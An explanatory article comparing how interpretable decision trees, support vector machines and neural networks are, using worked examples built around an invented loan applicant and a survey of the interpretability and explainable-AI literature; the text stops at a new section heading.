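# Decision trees, support vector machines and deep networks: how interpretable each is, and what an explanation gives people subject to automated decisions

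## What it means for a model to be interpretable and for a decision to be explained

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use computer models to make or support decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to treat first, or whether to release a defendant before trial. Developers build many of these models by machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from records of past cases. Some models are small enough for a person to read from beginning to end. Others contain millions of numbers that combine in ways nobody can follow. Researchers call a model interpretable when people can understand how it works. A related field, explainable AI, tries to give reasons for the decisions of models that nobody can read.

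Neither "interpretable" nor "explained" has an agreed definition, and a bank can meet one definition while its customer still doesn't understand the decision. Ana, an invented applicant, earns 28,000 euros a year, owes 12,000 and has been in her job for one year. The bank's model recommends refusing her application, and the bank refuses it.

### Models, inputs and training

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, given a set of parameters. Ana's input is the three numbers 28, 12 and 1. The parameters are the numbers inside the function, and training is the procedure that sets them. The bank's program starts with past loans, each listing the applicant's figures and whether the applicant repaid, and adjusts the parameters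 until the predictions come close to what happened. Developers then check the model on loans they left out of training. The loan data is tabular, which means it has a row for each applicant and a column for each meaningful field.

Suppose that the bank's model first checks whether the applicant owes more than 10 thousand euros. If she does, it checks whether she has been in her job for less than two years. It refuses her application if both are true and approves it otherwise. This model is a very small decision tree, with 10 and 2 as its parameters. It doesn't use Ana's income.

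### Who needs the explanation

An explanation of Ana's refusal has at least three possible readers. The bank's engineer needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants, to find a fault before it affects thousands of them. The loan officer is an operator, someone who uses the model's output at work, and has to judge whether to follow the recommendation in this case. The officer may know something that is not in the data, such as a promotion Ana starts next month. Ana is the decision subject. She may want to check that the bank had her figures right and contest the refusal if it did not. She may also want recourse, meaning a change she can make that would get her a different decision from the same system.

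*A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports that Zhou and Danks divide the audience along the same lines, into engineers, users and the people whom a decision affects. They argue that researchers should measure interpretability against each group's own goals, and that clear criteria for doing so do not yet exist. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Lipton (2016) proposes that an explanation for someone in Ana's position must rest on claims that she could show to be false, and must give her some way to dispute them and get the decision changed. Lipton found little published work on interpretability that dealt with contesting decisions.

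The readers also differ in how much of the model they need to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish global interpretability, which means knowing the general patterns in a model, from local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for one decision, such as a rejected loan. "The bank refuses people who owe more than 10 thousand and have under two years in their job" explains the whole model. "The bank refused Ana because she owes 12 thousand and has one year in her job" explains one decision. The engineer looking for bias needs the global explanation. Ana may be content with the local one, although it does not tell her the bank's limits for debt and time in a job.

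### What makes a model readable

Lipton's paper is the usual starting point for definitions. It divides transparency, the opposite of opacity, into three notions that apply to different things.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every step to the prediction. The loan officer can do this for the two-question tree in a few seconds. With larger trees, following one prediction can be much easier than understanding the whole model, because the size of a tree can grow much faster than the path any one applicant takes through it. In a full tree twenty questions deep, Ana could follow her path through twenty questions, but the engineer could not take in the whole tree, which has over a million end points. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, caps the depth of its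 standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning, as "owes more than 10 thousand" does. Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

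Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. They have no comparable guarantee for deep networks, which have many layers of calculation. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), arranges the three as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not require this. Ana can run a small tree by hand without knowing how the bank's program found it, and the training procedure hardly matters for her purposes.

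Lipton concludes from simulatability that no family of models is inherently interpretable. What counts as reasonable time is a matter of judgement, but human capacity is limited, so a linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### How to test a claim of interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can be explained or shown to people in terms they understand. The definition is loose. They observed that researchers mostly trusted that they would know interpretability when they saw it, and their larger contribution is a scheme for checking whether a method meets the definition.

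In the most demanding test in the scheme, called application-grounded, real users do their real task. At Ana's bank, loan officers would work with and without explanations, and the researcher would count how many mistaken refusals they caught. A human-grounded test also uses real people but simplifies the task. Volunteers might see an explanation and an applicant's figures and predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to change. A functionally-grounded test uses no people. Instead, the researcher picks a measurable stand-in, such as the number of questions in a tree, and tries to improve it. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have already shown that the kind of model in question helps. A paper that reports a smaller tree therefore needs evidence from an experiment with loan officers, its own or someone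 else's, to show that the tree would help them.

They also ask when interpretability is needed. It is unnecessary for software that sorts letters by postal code, because errors do little harm or long use has shown that the system is reliable. It is needed when the developers could not fully specify what they wanted. For example, a bank may want a fair model but be unable to define fairness completely in a formula. An explanation lets people look for what the formula left out.

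### Interpretable models and explained ones

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. An interpretable model has a form people can follow, so the model itself serves as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is something separate, trained or computed afterwards to account for the outputs of a model nobody can follow. Rudin uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. Publishing a secret two-question tree would let everyone follow it, but publishing every number in an overly complicated model would not make it understandable.

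Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that any explanation worth having separately from the model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be equal to the model, and the bank could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of cases misdescribes it on the other 10 per cent, and the reader does not know which cases those are.

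Matching a model's outputs is also not enough to explain them, because the explanation can still misstate how the model calculated them. Rudin's example comes from models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such models generally use age and criminal history, not race, but in the data Rudin had seen, both factors were correlated with race. A second model that used race could reproduce many of the predictions, and would then yield the false explanation that the first model predicts an arrest because the person is black. Rudin proposes calling such accounts summaries of predictions, or trends, rather than explanations.

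An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right, without being faithful, meaning that it reports what drove the decision. If the bank tells Ana that it refused her because her income is low, the reason is plausible but, under the two-question tree, false. She might find better-paid work, apply again and be refused again. Lipton gives a human example from college admissions, where officials have cited virtues such as leadership or originality for choices that often disguised discrimination. A common definition measures interpretability by how well people can grasp what caused a decision. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that, under this definition, an account can satisfy its reader without reflecting the model's mechanism.

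Rudin concludes that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. That conclusion also depends on the claim that these models lose little or no accuracy, but the argument about faithfulness does not. That argument, however, covers only explanations of a whole model. A statement about one decision, such as "with debts of 10 thousand, the model would have approved you", can be exactly right without standing in for the model.

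### What people ask for when they ask why

Computer scientists wrote most of these definitions with models in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, started instead from how people explain things to one another, reviewing more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and finds that such questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another they had expected, even when they do not mention the alternative.

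The right answer depends on the alternative. Suppose Ana asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her. Either her debts of 12 thousand or her single year in the job would answer the question, since a change in either would have reversed the decision. But if she asks why it refused her and approved a colleague with the same debts and four years' service, only her single year in the job answers it. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same research, notes that this makes explaining easier, because whoever answers needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the outcome.

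Miller also finds that people rarely expect or want the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of very many, with predictable biases. Statistics satisfy them less than causes do, so hearing that applicants like her often default would not help Ana much. Explanation is also a social exchange in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes. Miller warns that the experts who understand models best are poorly placed to judge what helps a lay reader.

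These findings come mostly from research on how people explain things to each other in everyday life, so applying them to a letter from a bank is an inference, though a reasonable one. They are also in tension with faithfulness, because a bank that may choose one true reason out of several can choose the one least likely to provoke a complaint.

### A property of the model or a relation to its reader

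Gambhir and colleagues hold that a model's interpretability depends mainly on its form. They argue that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because the reader follows the shape of the equation, not the number in it. On this view, interpretability is a property of the model, like its length, and can be described by inspecting the model.

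*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability relative to a given user, who must be able to predict the model's outputs. The model should also discard information the task does not need, use variables that mean what the user takes them to mean, and have a form the user can reason about. For example, a person who thinks only in straight-line relationships needs a linear model. Predicting outputs is not a sufficient test on its own, partly because nobody could check every possible input. Even a black-and-white image of ten pixels by ten has 2^100 possible versions, or about a million trillion trillion. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) sets similar conditions for a user with limited computing ability, and *GFGE* (2026), a framework for combining explanation methods, notes that two people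 may interpret the same display differently.

The two positions overlap. Gambhir and colleagues also call interpretability a user-defined concept, and Barbiero and colleagues also place formal requirements on the model. A model's form limits what any reader can do with it, and the reader's knowledge and time determine how much of that they achieve. The relational definition is more useful for Ana's case because it requires anyone who calls a model interpretable to say for whom. But Barbiero and colleagues take the user's reasoning ability as given, and only experiments can show what loan applicants can in fact follow.

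How form helps a reader is the subject of a paper by the University of Bern philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, who asks why experts find linear models and small trees readable. The reasons turn out to be different. Imagine that the bank used a linear score instead of the tree:

score = −10 + 0.5 × income − debts + 2 × years in job

Ana's score is −10 + 14 − 12 + 2 = −6, and the bank refuses anyone below zero. Another thousand euros of income adds half a point to any applicant's score, whatever their income, so a reader who learns how the score responds at one point knows how it responds everywhere. In the tree, the effect of a change depends on its size and on the applicant's other details. Cutting Ana's debts from 12 to 11 changes nothing, but cutting them to 10 reverses the decision. For her colleague with four years' service, debts make no difference. A reader understands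 a tree by starting at the top and seeing how its questions divide all applicants into groups.

Räz finds four features that affect readability: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far each input's effect departs from a straight line, and how much inputs interact. Deep networks do badly on all four. In other models, the features trade off against one another. The two-question tree has an interaction, since debts matter only for people new to their jobs, but it is still easy to read. Räz therefore doubts that one number could measure how interpretable a model is. The analysis is based on the mathematics of the models and includes no tests with readers.

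### Whether the concept is confused

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a problem of interpretability to solve. Krishnan argues that "interpretable" and related terms lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical feature captures what they mean. People also want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justification or freedom from discrimination, which they may be able to secure directly. For example, a bank can look for discrimination by comparing its refusal rates across groups, without examining the model.

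Krishnan also separates causes from justifications, comparing tracing an input's path through a neural network to answering a question about one's reasons by describing one's neurons firing (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of *Against Interpretability*). Ana could receive a perfectly faithful account of the calculation and still not know whether the bank had good grounds to refuse her. Krishnan does not claim a decisive case for giving up the concepts.

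Räz replies that interpretability can mean different things for different models without being a confused concept. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods, and they can still check whether a given proof works. Similarly, we can state exactly what a reader grasps in a linear model and what they grasp in a tree, even though no single definition covers both.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, attribute the confusion to a failure to distinguish explanation from understanding. Ana's refusal follows deductively from a deep network's full arithmetic and her three numbers. They count that calculation as an explanation, and would count a longer one too. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but understanding varies from person to person, and an engineer may follow what a radiologist cannot. They use "interpretation" to mean turning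 an explanation into one that its audience understands better. Gambhir and colleagues reverse the order, so that one first interprets a model's structure and then explains it by connecting it with knowledge of the subject. Krishnan's complaint about vocabulary is fair on this evidence.

The advice to pursue the underlying aims directly suits the bank better than it suits Ana. The bank can correct a wrong figure and rerun the model, but Ana cannot run it and has to know which figures counted before she can sensibly ask anyone to check them.

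### Where the usual ranking comes from

Textbooks and surveys often rank models from most to least interpretable: linear models, decision trees, support vector machines (which draw a boundary between classes using selected past cases), ensembles that combine the predictions of many trees, and deep networks. This order began as expert opinion. Rudin traces an influential chart of it, which plots accuracy against explainability, to a funding announcement by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

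Experts have not always agreed on the order. The survey *Explainable AI* (2021) lists support vector machines among the transparent methods, along with logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. Lipton had earlier questioned the top of the order in KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), doubting that the large linear models used in practice are any easier to interpret than neural networks. In 2026, Seet and colleagues restated much of the order, ranking single trees and models that add up separate effects ahead of ensembles, and deep networks last. They argue that the more a model entangles its inputs, the harder it is to say what any one of them contributed. This is a good reason to expect the ranking to hold for models of similar size, but it doesn't settle how a large tree compares with a small network. Experiments with readers have tested only parts of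 the order.

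## How a decision tree, a support vector machine and a deep network each reach a decision

Ana's application contains only three numbers, so anyone with a calculator can run it through a small example of each kind of model. The tree, support vector machines and neural network below are invented, and all produce a refusal. They differ in what Ana or the loan officer can learn from the calculations, and in what Ana would have to change to be approved.

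### A decision tree

Suppose the bank replaces its two-question tree with a slightly larger one that also uses income. The tree first checks whether the applicant earns less than 30 thousand. If she does, the bank refuses her if she owes more than 10 thousand and approves her otherwise. If she earns 30 thousand or more, the bank refuses her only if she has been in her job for under two years and owes more than 10 thousand. The tree has four questions and five end points, called leaves.

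Ana earns 28 and owes 12, so she reaches a refusal after two questions. Her path, "income below 30, debts above 10", is a faithful account of how the tree reached its decision. She can also see from it that cutting her debts to 10 would reverse the outcome. But she could wrongly conclude that raising her income to 30 would do the same. The raise would move her to the other side of the tree, where her single year in the job and her debts would lead to another refusal. She can see this only by reading the branch that she did not take.

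### How a program chooses the questions

The bank's program built the tree from past loans. Here are twenty invented ones.

| Income | Debts | Years in job | Loans | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 30 | above 10 | half under 2 | 8 | defaulted |
| below 30 | 10 or less | half under 2 | 2 | repaid |
| 30 or more | above 10 | under 2 | 2 | defaulted |
| 30 or more | above 10 | 2 or more | 6 | repaid |
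| 30 or more | 10 or less | under 2 | 2 | repaid |

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for building a tree, which researchers call greedy. The program tries a question for each input and cut-off, keeps the one that best separates the loans by outcome, and repeats the process on the two resulting groups. It stops splitting a group when all the loans in it ended the same way or the tree reaches a size limit. The best-known program of this kind is CART, from 1984.

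CART usually measures separation by Gini impurity, which is 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of repaid and defaulted loans in a group. The impurity is 0 if every loan in the group ended the same way and 0.5 if the group is evenly mixed. All twenty loans together have an impurity of 0.5. The income question divides them into two groups of ten, one with eight defaults and one with two. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32, so the average is also 0.32. The debts question puts sixteen loans in one group, ten of them defaults, with an impurity of 0.47. The other four loans were all repaid, so their group has an impurity of 0. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.375. For years in the job, the average is 0.45. Income gives the lowest average, so the program starts with it.

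Counting errors instead of measuring Gini impurity works badly when a tree is built one question at a time. Among the ten loans to people earning 30 or more, approving everyone makes two mistakes. Adding the question about years in the job does not reduce that number, so a program that counted errors would stop. The Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.2, so CART continues, and the next question, about debts, removes both mistakes.

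A greedy program never changes an earlier split. Because it started with income, it needs a question about debts on both sides of that split, so the tree has five leaves. A tree that starts with debts can immediately approve everyone who owes 10 or less, then check the other applicants' income and then their years in the job. It has three questions and four leaves, and makes the same decision as the five-leaf tree for every possible applicant.

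Van der Linden and colleagues note that greedy trees can in theory be arbitrarily larger than the smallest tree that would do. In their tests on 109 datasets, CART without a depth limit was very slightly more accurate than optimal trees up to five questions deep, but its trees were five times as large. On electricity price data with ten thousand training cases, CART used over a hundred leaves to reach about the same accuracy as an optimal tree with eight. More data did not close the gap, because CART kept adding questions that added little information.

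### Why a retrained tree can look different

Leo Breiman, one of the creators of CART, gave trees an A+ for interpretability. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023), which quotes the grade, examines a weakness of trees, their instability when retrained on new data. For example, a hospital that retrains a tree as it records more patients may get a notably different one.

The twenty loans show how easily this happens. Suppose that two of the six customers in the fourth row had owed 10 thousand or less. The impurity after the debts question would fall from 0.375 to 0.29, below the 0.32 for income, so the program would start with debts instead of income and produce the smaller tree. Every applicant would still get the same decision.

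Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, call this structural instability and distinguish it from predictive instability, in which the outputs change. With real data, both can happen at once. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a guide for physicists, the different trees perform equally well if the training sample is large enough, but can vary greatly if it is small. Côté and Côté warn that experts may stop trusting a model whose interpretation shifts at each update. Ana could have a similar complaint if she applied twice and received different reasons from two trees whose decisions matched for every applicant.

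### Searching for the best small tree

The alternative to greedy choice is to compare whole trees. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, present a program for this called GOSDT. It gives each tree a penalty score:

penalty score = share of loans misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.02, the tree that starts with income scores 0.10 and the tree that starts with debts scores 0.08, so GOSDT selects the smaller tree, which starts with debts. If λ is 0.2, the best tree has a single question, about income, and gets four of the twenty loans wrong.

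The search is difficult because there are so many possible trees. With twenty yes-or-no inputs, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four, a figure that *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work. GOSDT avoids examining most of them. For each group of loans, it calculates a limit on how well any further questions could do. If that limit is worse than the best tree found so far, it discards every tree that would continue from there. It also solves each group only once. Asking about income and then debts leads to the same eight loans as asking in the reverse order, so the program can reuse the answer. Unlike CART, GOSDT proves that no tree has a better score on the training data if its search finishes, and reports how far from the best its current tree might be if the developer stops it early.

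The proof takes time, especially with inputs such as income, where every distinct value in the data adds a possible cut-off. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, report that exact search on such inputs is typically practical only to a depth of three or four. They propose a search that spreads computation across the tree, so that the developer has a good tree whenever they stop the search. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT with guesses from a larger model that combines many trees.

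Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, found that greedy choices do most of their damage near the top of a tree. Their program SPLIT searches thoroughly there and uses greedy choices lower down to guide the search. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, and lost a negligible amount of accuracy. They also proved that for some data a greedy program does little better than a coin toss, while SPLIT is almost always right. Greedy choices can fail when two questions help only in combination. For example, if people default when exactly one of two conditions holds, asking about either condition alone may not reduce the impurity.

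### Several trees, one rule

Many trees are usually nearly as good as the best one. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, counted such trees for the task of predicting which of 6,907 people released from prison would be arrested again within two years. They found about 12,800 on average. Only about 2,100 of these differed from one another in any prediction, and the rest repeated the same rules with the questions arranged differently.

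The order of the tree's questions affects the explanation Ana gets. The bank could ask about debts, then years in the job, then income, and still make every decision as before. Ana's path would then be "debts above 10, under two years in the job", with no mention of her income. Both this path and the earlier one are faithful to the trees they come from, so by choosing a tree, the bank would also choose which reason to give her.

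McTavish and colleagues remove the arbitrary order by rewriting a tree as a list of conditions. The bank now refuses applicants if their debts are above 10 and their income is below 30, or if their debts are above 10 and they have under two years in the job. Every tree that makes the same decisions yields the same list. Ana meets both conditions, and each is a sufficient reason for her refusal, meaning a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. The list also helps when data are missing. If the bank did not know Ana's income, it could not get past the first question in the tree that starts with income, but her debts and single year in the job would still meet the second condition on the list.

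The other 2,100 or so rules give different decisions for some people, and training data alone gives the bank little reason to choose one rule over another. Heile and colleagues show that restricting the cut-offs in advance, a common shortcut, can leave out many of these rules and some of the inputs they use. If the bank allowed its program only three possible cut-offs for income, the program might never find an equally good tree that approved Ana.

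### A linear support vector machine

A support vector machine scores each applicant and refuses anyone below zero. The simplest kind is linear. The bank's version is:

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debts + 0.3 × years − 1

Ana's score is 2.8 − 2.4 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.3.

The model is a support vector machine because of how training sets its weights. Each past loan is treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each input. The points that score exactly zero form a flat boundary through this space. If one such boundary can separate the repaid loans from the defaults, many others usually can too. Training selects the one with the widest empty strip around it, called the margin. The score is +1 at one edge of the strip and −1 at the other, and the strip's width is 2 ÷ √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²), where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the three weights. Smaller weights therefore mean a wider margin. For the bank's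 weights, the width is 2 ÷ √0.14, or about 5.3.

Real loans rarely separate perfectly, so training allows some to fall on the wrong side of their edge. Each repaid loan should score at least +1 and each default −1 or lower. The amount by which a loan misses its target is its shortfall. Training then finds the weights and the constant that minimise

½ × (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) + C × (sum of all shortfalls)

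The developer sets C. A larger C allows fewer shortfalls but may narrow the margin. The training problem has a single lowest value, which standard methods find reliably. Developers usually rescale the inputs first, because otherwise the distances depend on whether the bank records income in euros or thousands of euros.

Only some past loans affect the boundary. *Support vectors output in SVM widget* (AJDA, 2015), written for users of the Orange software, explains that the margin touches a small number of cases, called support vectors. If the loans do not separate perfectly, those inside the margin or on the wrong side of it are also support vectors. If the bank deleted any other loan and retrained the machine, it would get the same boundary.

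Ana can read the score without knowing any of this. She can see that her income added 2.8 points and her debts took away 2.4. She can also work out that she would reach zero by cutting her debts to 10.5, earning 31 or staying in her job for another year. Her score lies inside the margin, so her case is close, although −0.3 is not a probability of default. The 2021 survey that listed support vector machines as transparent was right about this kind when it has few inputs.

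### A kernel machine

A flat boundary cannot express a rule such as "debts matter only for people new to their jobs". Support vector machines handle such rules by using kernels, which are measures of similarity between two cases. The change starts from a fact about the linear machine. Its weights are themselves sums over the support vectors, so the score can be written as a comparison of the applicant with each of those past customers. In the linear machine, the comparisons add up to a single weight for each input, and the bank can then forget the customers. A kernel machine uses a different comparison:

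score = a₁ × K(customer 1, applicant) + a₂ × K(customer 2, applicant) + … + b

Each a is a number set in training, positive for a customer who repaid and negative for one who defaulted, and b is a constant. The most common choice for K is the radial basis function, or RBF:

K = exp(−γ × squared distance)

The similarity is 1 for identical applicants and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The developer sets the number γ, which controls how quickly the similarity falls. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in income, debts and years. Suppose γ is 0.1, b is 0.1 and the machine stores three customers.

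| Income, debts, years | Outcome | a | Squared distance from Ana | Similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 13, 1 | defaulted | −1.0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 0.82 | −0.82 |
| 30, 10, 2 | repaid | 0.6 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 31, 12, 2 | repaid | 0.4 | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The contributions and the constant add up to −0.33, so the bank refuses Ana. The loan officer could tell her that she closely resembles a customer who defaulted, which is a fair account of the calculation when the model stores only three customers. If it stores thousands, the decision may depend on many small contributions, in which case no single resemblance explains it.

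The machine has no debt weight for Ana to read. If she cut her debts from 12 to 11 thousand, her score would rise by 0.28. But a cut from 8 to 7 would lower it by 0.06, because it would move her away from the customers who repaid. If she paid off everything, her score would be about 0.10, lower than if she still owed 9. An applicant who earned 5 thousand and owed 60 thousand would be so unlike all three customers that only the constant would remain in the score, and the bank would approve the loan. A realistic machine would store more cases and give less odd results in the range they cover. With an RBF kernel, though, the score always approaches the constant far from the stored cases.

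The inputs have no fixed weights because the RBF similarity multiplies a factor for income, a factor for debts and a factor for years. The effect of each input depends on the other two, and differs for every stored customer. Martens, Baesens and colleagues (2017) describe the same thing geometrically in *Adding Comprehensibility to Support Vector Machine Models Using Rule Extraction Techniques*. A kernel machine draws a flat boundary, but in a different space with many more dimensions, possibly infinitely many. For the RBF kernel the number is infinite, so nobody could write out a list of weights.

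Some kernels are easier to interpret. A polynomial kernel of degree two on Ana's three inputs is equivalent to a linear score with ten terms, such as income squared and income times debts. Vinge and McKelvey, in *Understanding Support Vector Machines with Polynomial Kernels*, show that such models consist of terms related to statistical moments (quantities like averages and variances) of the support vectors, and an engineer can learn something from these terms. But the number of terms grows quickly, and a polynomial of degree three on a hundred inputs has 176,851.

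### Nomograms and extracted rules

A nomogram is a chart with a scale for each input. The reader finds the points for each input on its scale and adds them up. On a nomogram of the bank's linear machine, Ana would read 2.8 points for income, −2.4 for debts and 0.3 for years. Jakulin, Mozina and colleagues (2005) drew nomograms for support vector machines and made the scales meaningful by using logistic regression to turn the distance from the boundary into a probability. They concluded from case studies that the charts could clearly show the structure of a model considered a black box.

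A chart of separate scales can be exact only if the kernel is a sum of parts that each depend on one input. Charts for pairs of inputs can also show parts that depend on two. The RBF kernel multiplies all its inputs together, so the developer has to switch to a simpler kernel or accept an incomplete chart. A simpler kernel cannot capture the complicated interactions that may have been the reason for choosing a kernel machine. Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, proposed a nomogram that uses colour. They observed that people still used these machines as black boxes more than a decade after the first charts, especially with non-linear kernels.

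Rule extraction produces if-then rules that imitate the machine. Barakat and Diederich, in *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, distinguish two approaches. Decompositional methods build rules from the machine's support vectors, while learning-based methods learn rules from its decisions. For example, the bank could run thousands of applicants through the kernel machine and train a small tree to reproduce its decisions. Another technique, sequential covering, finds a rule that fits some of the cases, sets those cases aside and looks for a rule for the rest.

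Suppose the extracted rule for people like Ana is "refuse if debts are above 11". It gives the right answer for Ana. If she cut her debts to 11, the rule would approve her, but the machine would score her at −0.04 and refuse her. She would have to cut them to about 10.8, a figure that would change with her income or time in the job. More rules could match the machine more closely, but the list would be harder to read.

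How much this matters depends on what the bank does with the rules. *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* aims to keep as much of the machine's accuracy as possible in rules that people can interpret. If the rules predict repayment almost as well, the bank can use them instead of the machine, and they then describe its decisions exactly. If the bank keeps the machine and sends Ana the rules, they are a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong in her case.

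### A neural network

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small calculations called units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. The bank's network has two units in one layer:

h₁ = max(0, 0.1 × income − 0.1 × debts)

h₂ = max(0, 0.2 × debts − 0.5 × years)

score = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, …) replaces any negative result with zero. For Ana, h₁ is 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6 and h₂ is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. Her score is −0.3, and the bank refuses her. Engineers call this calculation from input to output the forward pass.

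A network this small is readable. The unit h₁ measures how far income exceeds debts, and h₂ measures debts that time in the job does not yet offset. When both units are above zero, the score equals 0.1 × income − 0.3 × debts + 0.5 × years. Ana could use these weights to find that cutting her debts to 11 would bring her score to zero. But for someone with Ana's debts and five years in the job, h₂ is zero, so these weights don't apply and further years add nothing to the score.

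The network therefore divides the possible inputs into regions and uses a linear score in each, and each unit adds a boundary. With three inputs per applicant, a single layer of 40 units can create up to 10,701 regions, each with its own weights. An engineer can still compute the exact weights for Ana's region. These show how small changes to her inputs would affect her score, but not how much her inputs could change before she crossed into another region.

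A deep network has many layers, and the units in each layer take their inputs from the layer before. If two neighbouring layers have a thousand units each, a million weights may connect them. Räz notes that the weights in a linear model translate directly into its behaviour, but those in a deep network have no such straightforward relation to the output. Changing one weight in an early layer alters the inputs to later layers, and the effect depends on which units are above zero for that applicant.

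Images and text add a further difficulty because each raw input means little alone. A network receives a photograph as the brightness of each pixel, and no single pixel is meaningful in the way that income is. During training, early layers typically learn to detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into textures and parts of objects. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers and updates the list at every layer based on the surrounding text. Nobody chooses or names these learned features. Seet and colleagues argue that networks tend to represent more features than they have units, so one unit helps encode several unrelated concepts and one concept is spread over many units. Researchers disagree about how common this is. Even if each unit had one clear meaning, someone trying to understand a decision would still have to follow how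 millions of units combine.

### What defeats a reader

Trees become hard to read as they grow, and some data requires large trees. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, point out that an ordinary question can only split one input at one cut-off. If risk rises, falls and rises again as income increases, the tree has to ask about income several times, and the reader has to piece the pattern together. They let each question use a curve instead, which the reader can view as a chart. In one small example, this reduced a tree from six questions to two. Other researchers let each question combine several inputs, as in "is income minus twice the debts below 5?". This also shortens trees, but Upadhya and Cohen consider such questions hard to interpret when they involve many inputs.

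Combining trees usually makes predictions more accurate but harder to explain. A random forest trains each tree on a different sample of the data and takes a vote. Boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by those before it, and adds up their outputs. Suppose that 290 trees in a forest of 500 vote to refuse Ana. The loan officer could follow any one of them, but the 290 might refuse her for different reasons, and no single tree decided the outcome. In a boosted model, most trees correct other trees and mean little on their own. Merging the forest into a single tree would not solve the problem, because if the trees together used 50 cut-offs for each of Ana's three inputs, the merged tree might have to distinguish 132,651 groups of applicants.

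An ordinary forest is unreadable because it has many trees that each combine inputs in their own way. If each tree in a boosted model used only one input, all the trees about income would add up to a single curve, as would those about debts and those about years. The bank could then print three charts, even if the model had thousands of trees. Explainable boosting machines work this way, with extra charts for selected pairs of inputs. Côté and Côté count them as transparent but call ordinary boosted trees black boxes.

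If her income and time in the job stayed the same, Ana would have to cut her debts of 12 thousand by a different amount to be approved under each of the bank's four models.

| Model | What enters the calculation for Ana | Level to which she would have to cut her debts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | two of the four questions | 10 |
| Linear support vector machine | one weight for each input and a constant | 10.5 |
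| Kernel machine | every stored customer | about 10.8 |
| Neural network | every unit | 11 |

The middle column shows why growth affects the models so differently. Ana's path through a tree can stay short even when the whole tree is very large. A forest, a kernel machine and an ordinary network have no such short path, because every tree votes, every stored customer contributes to the score, and each layer's result depends on the layers before it. The calculation behind a single refusal therefore grows with the model, so developers turn to separate explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input mattered.

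## What can be proved about the difficulty of explaining each model

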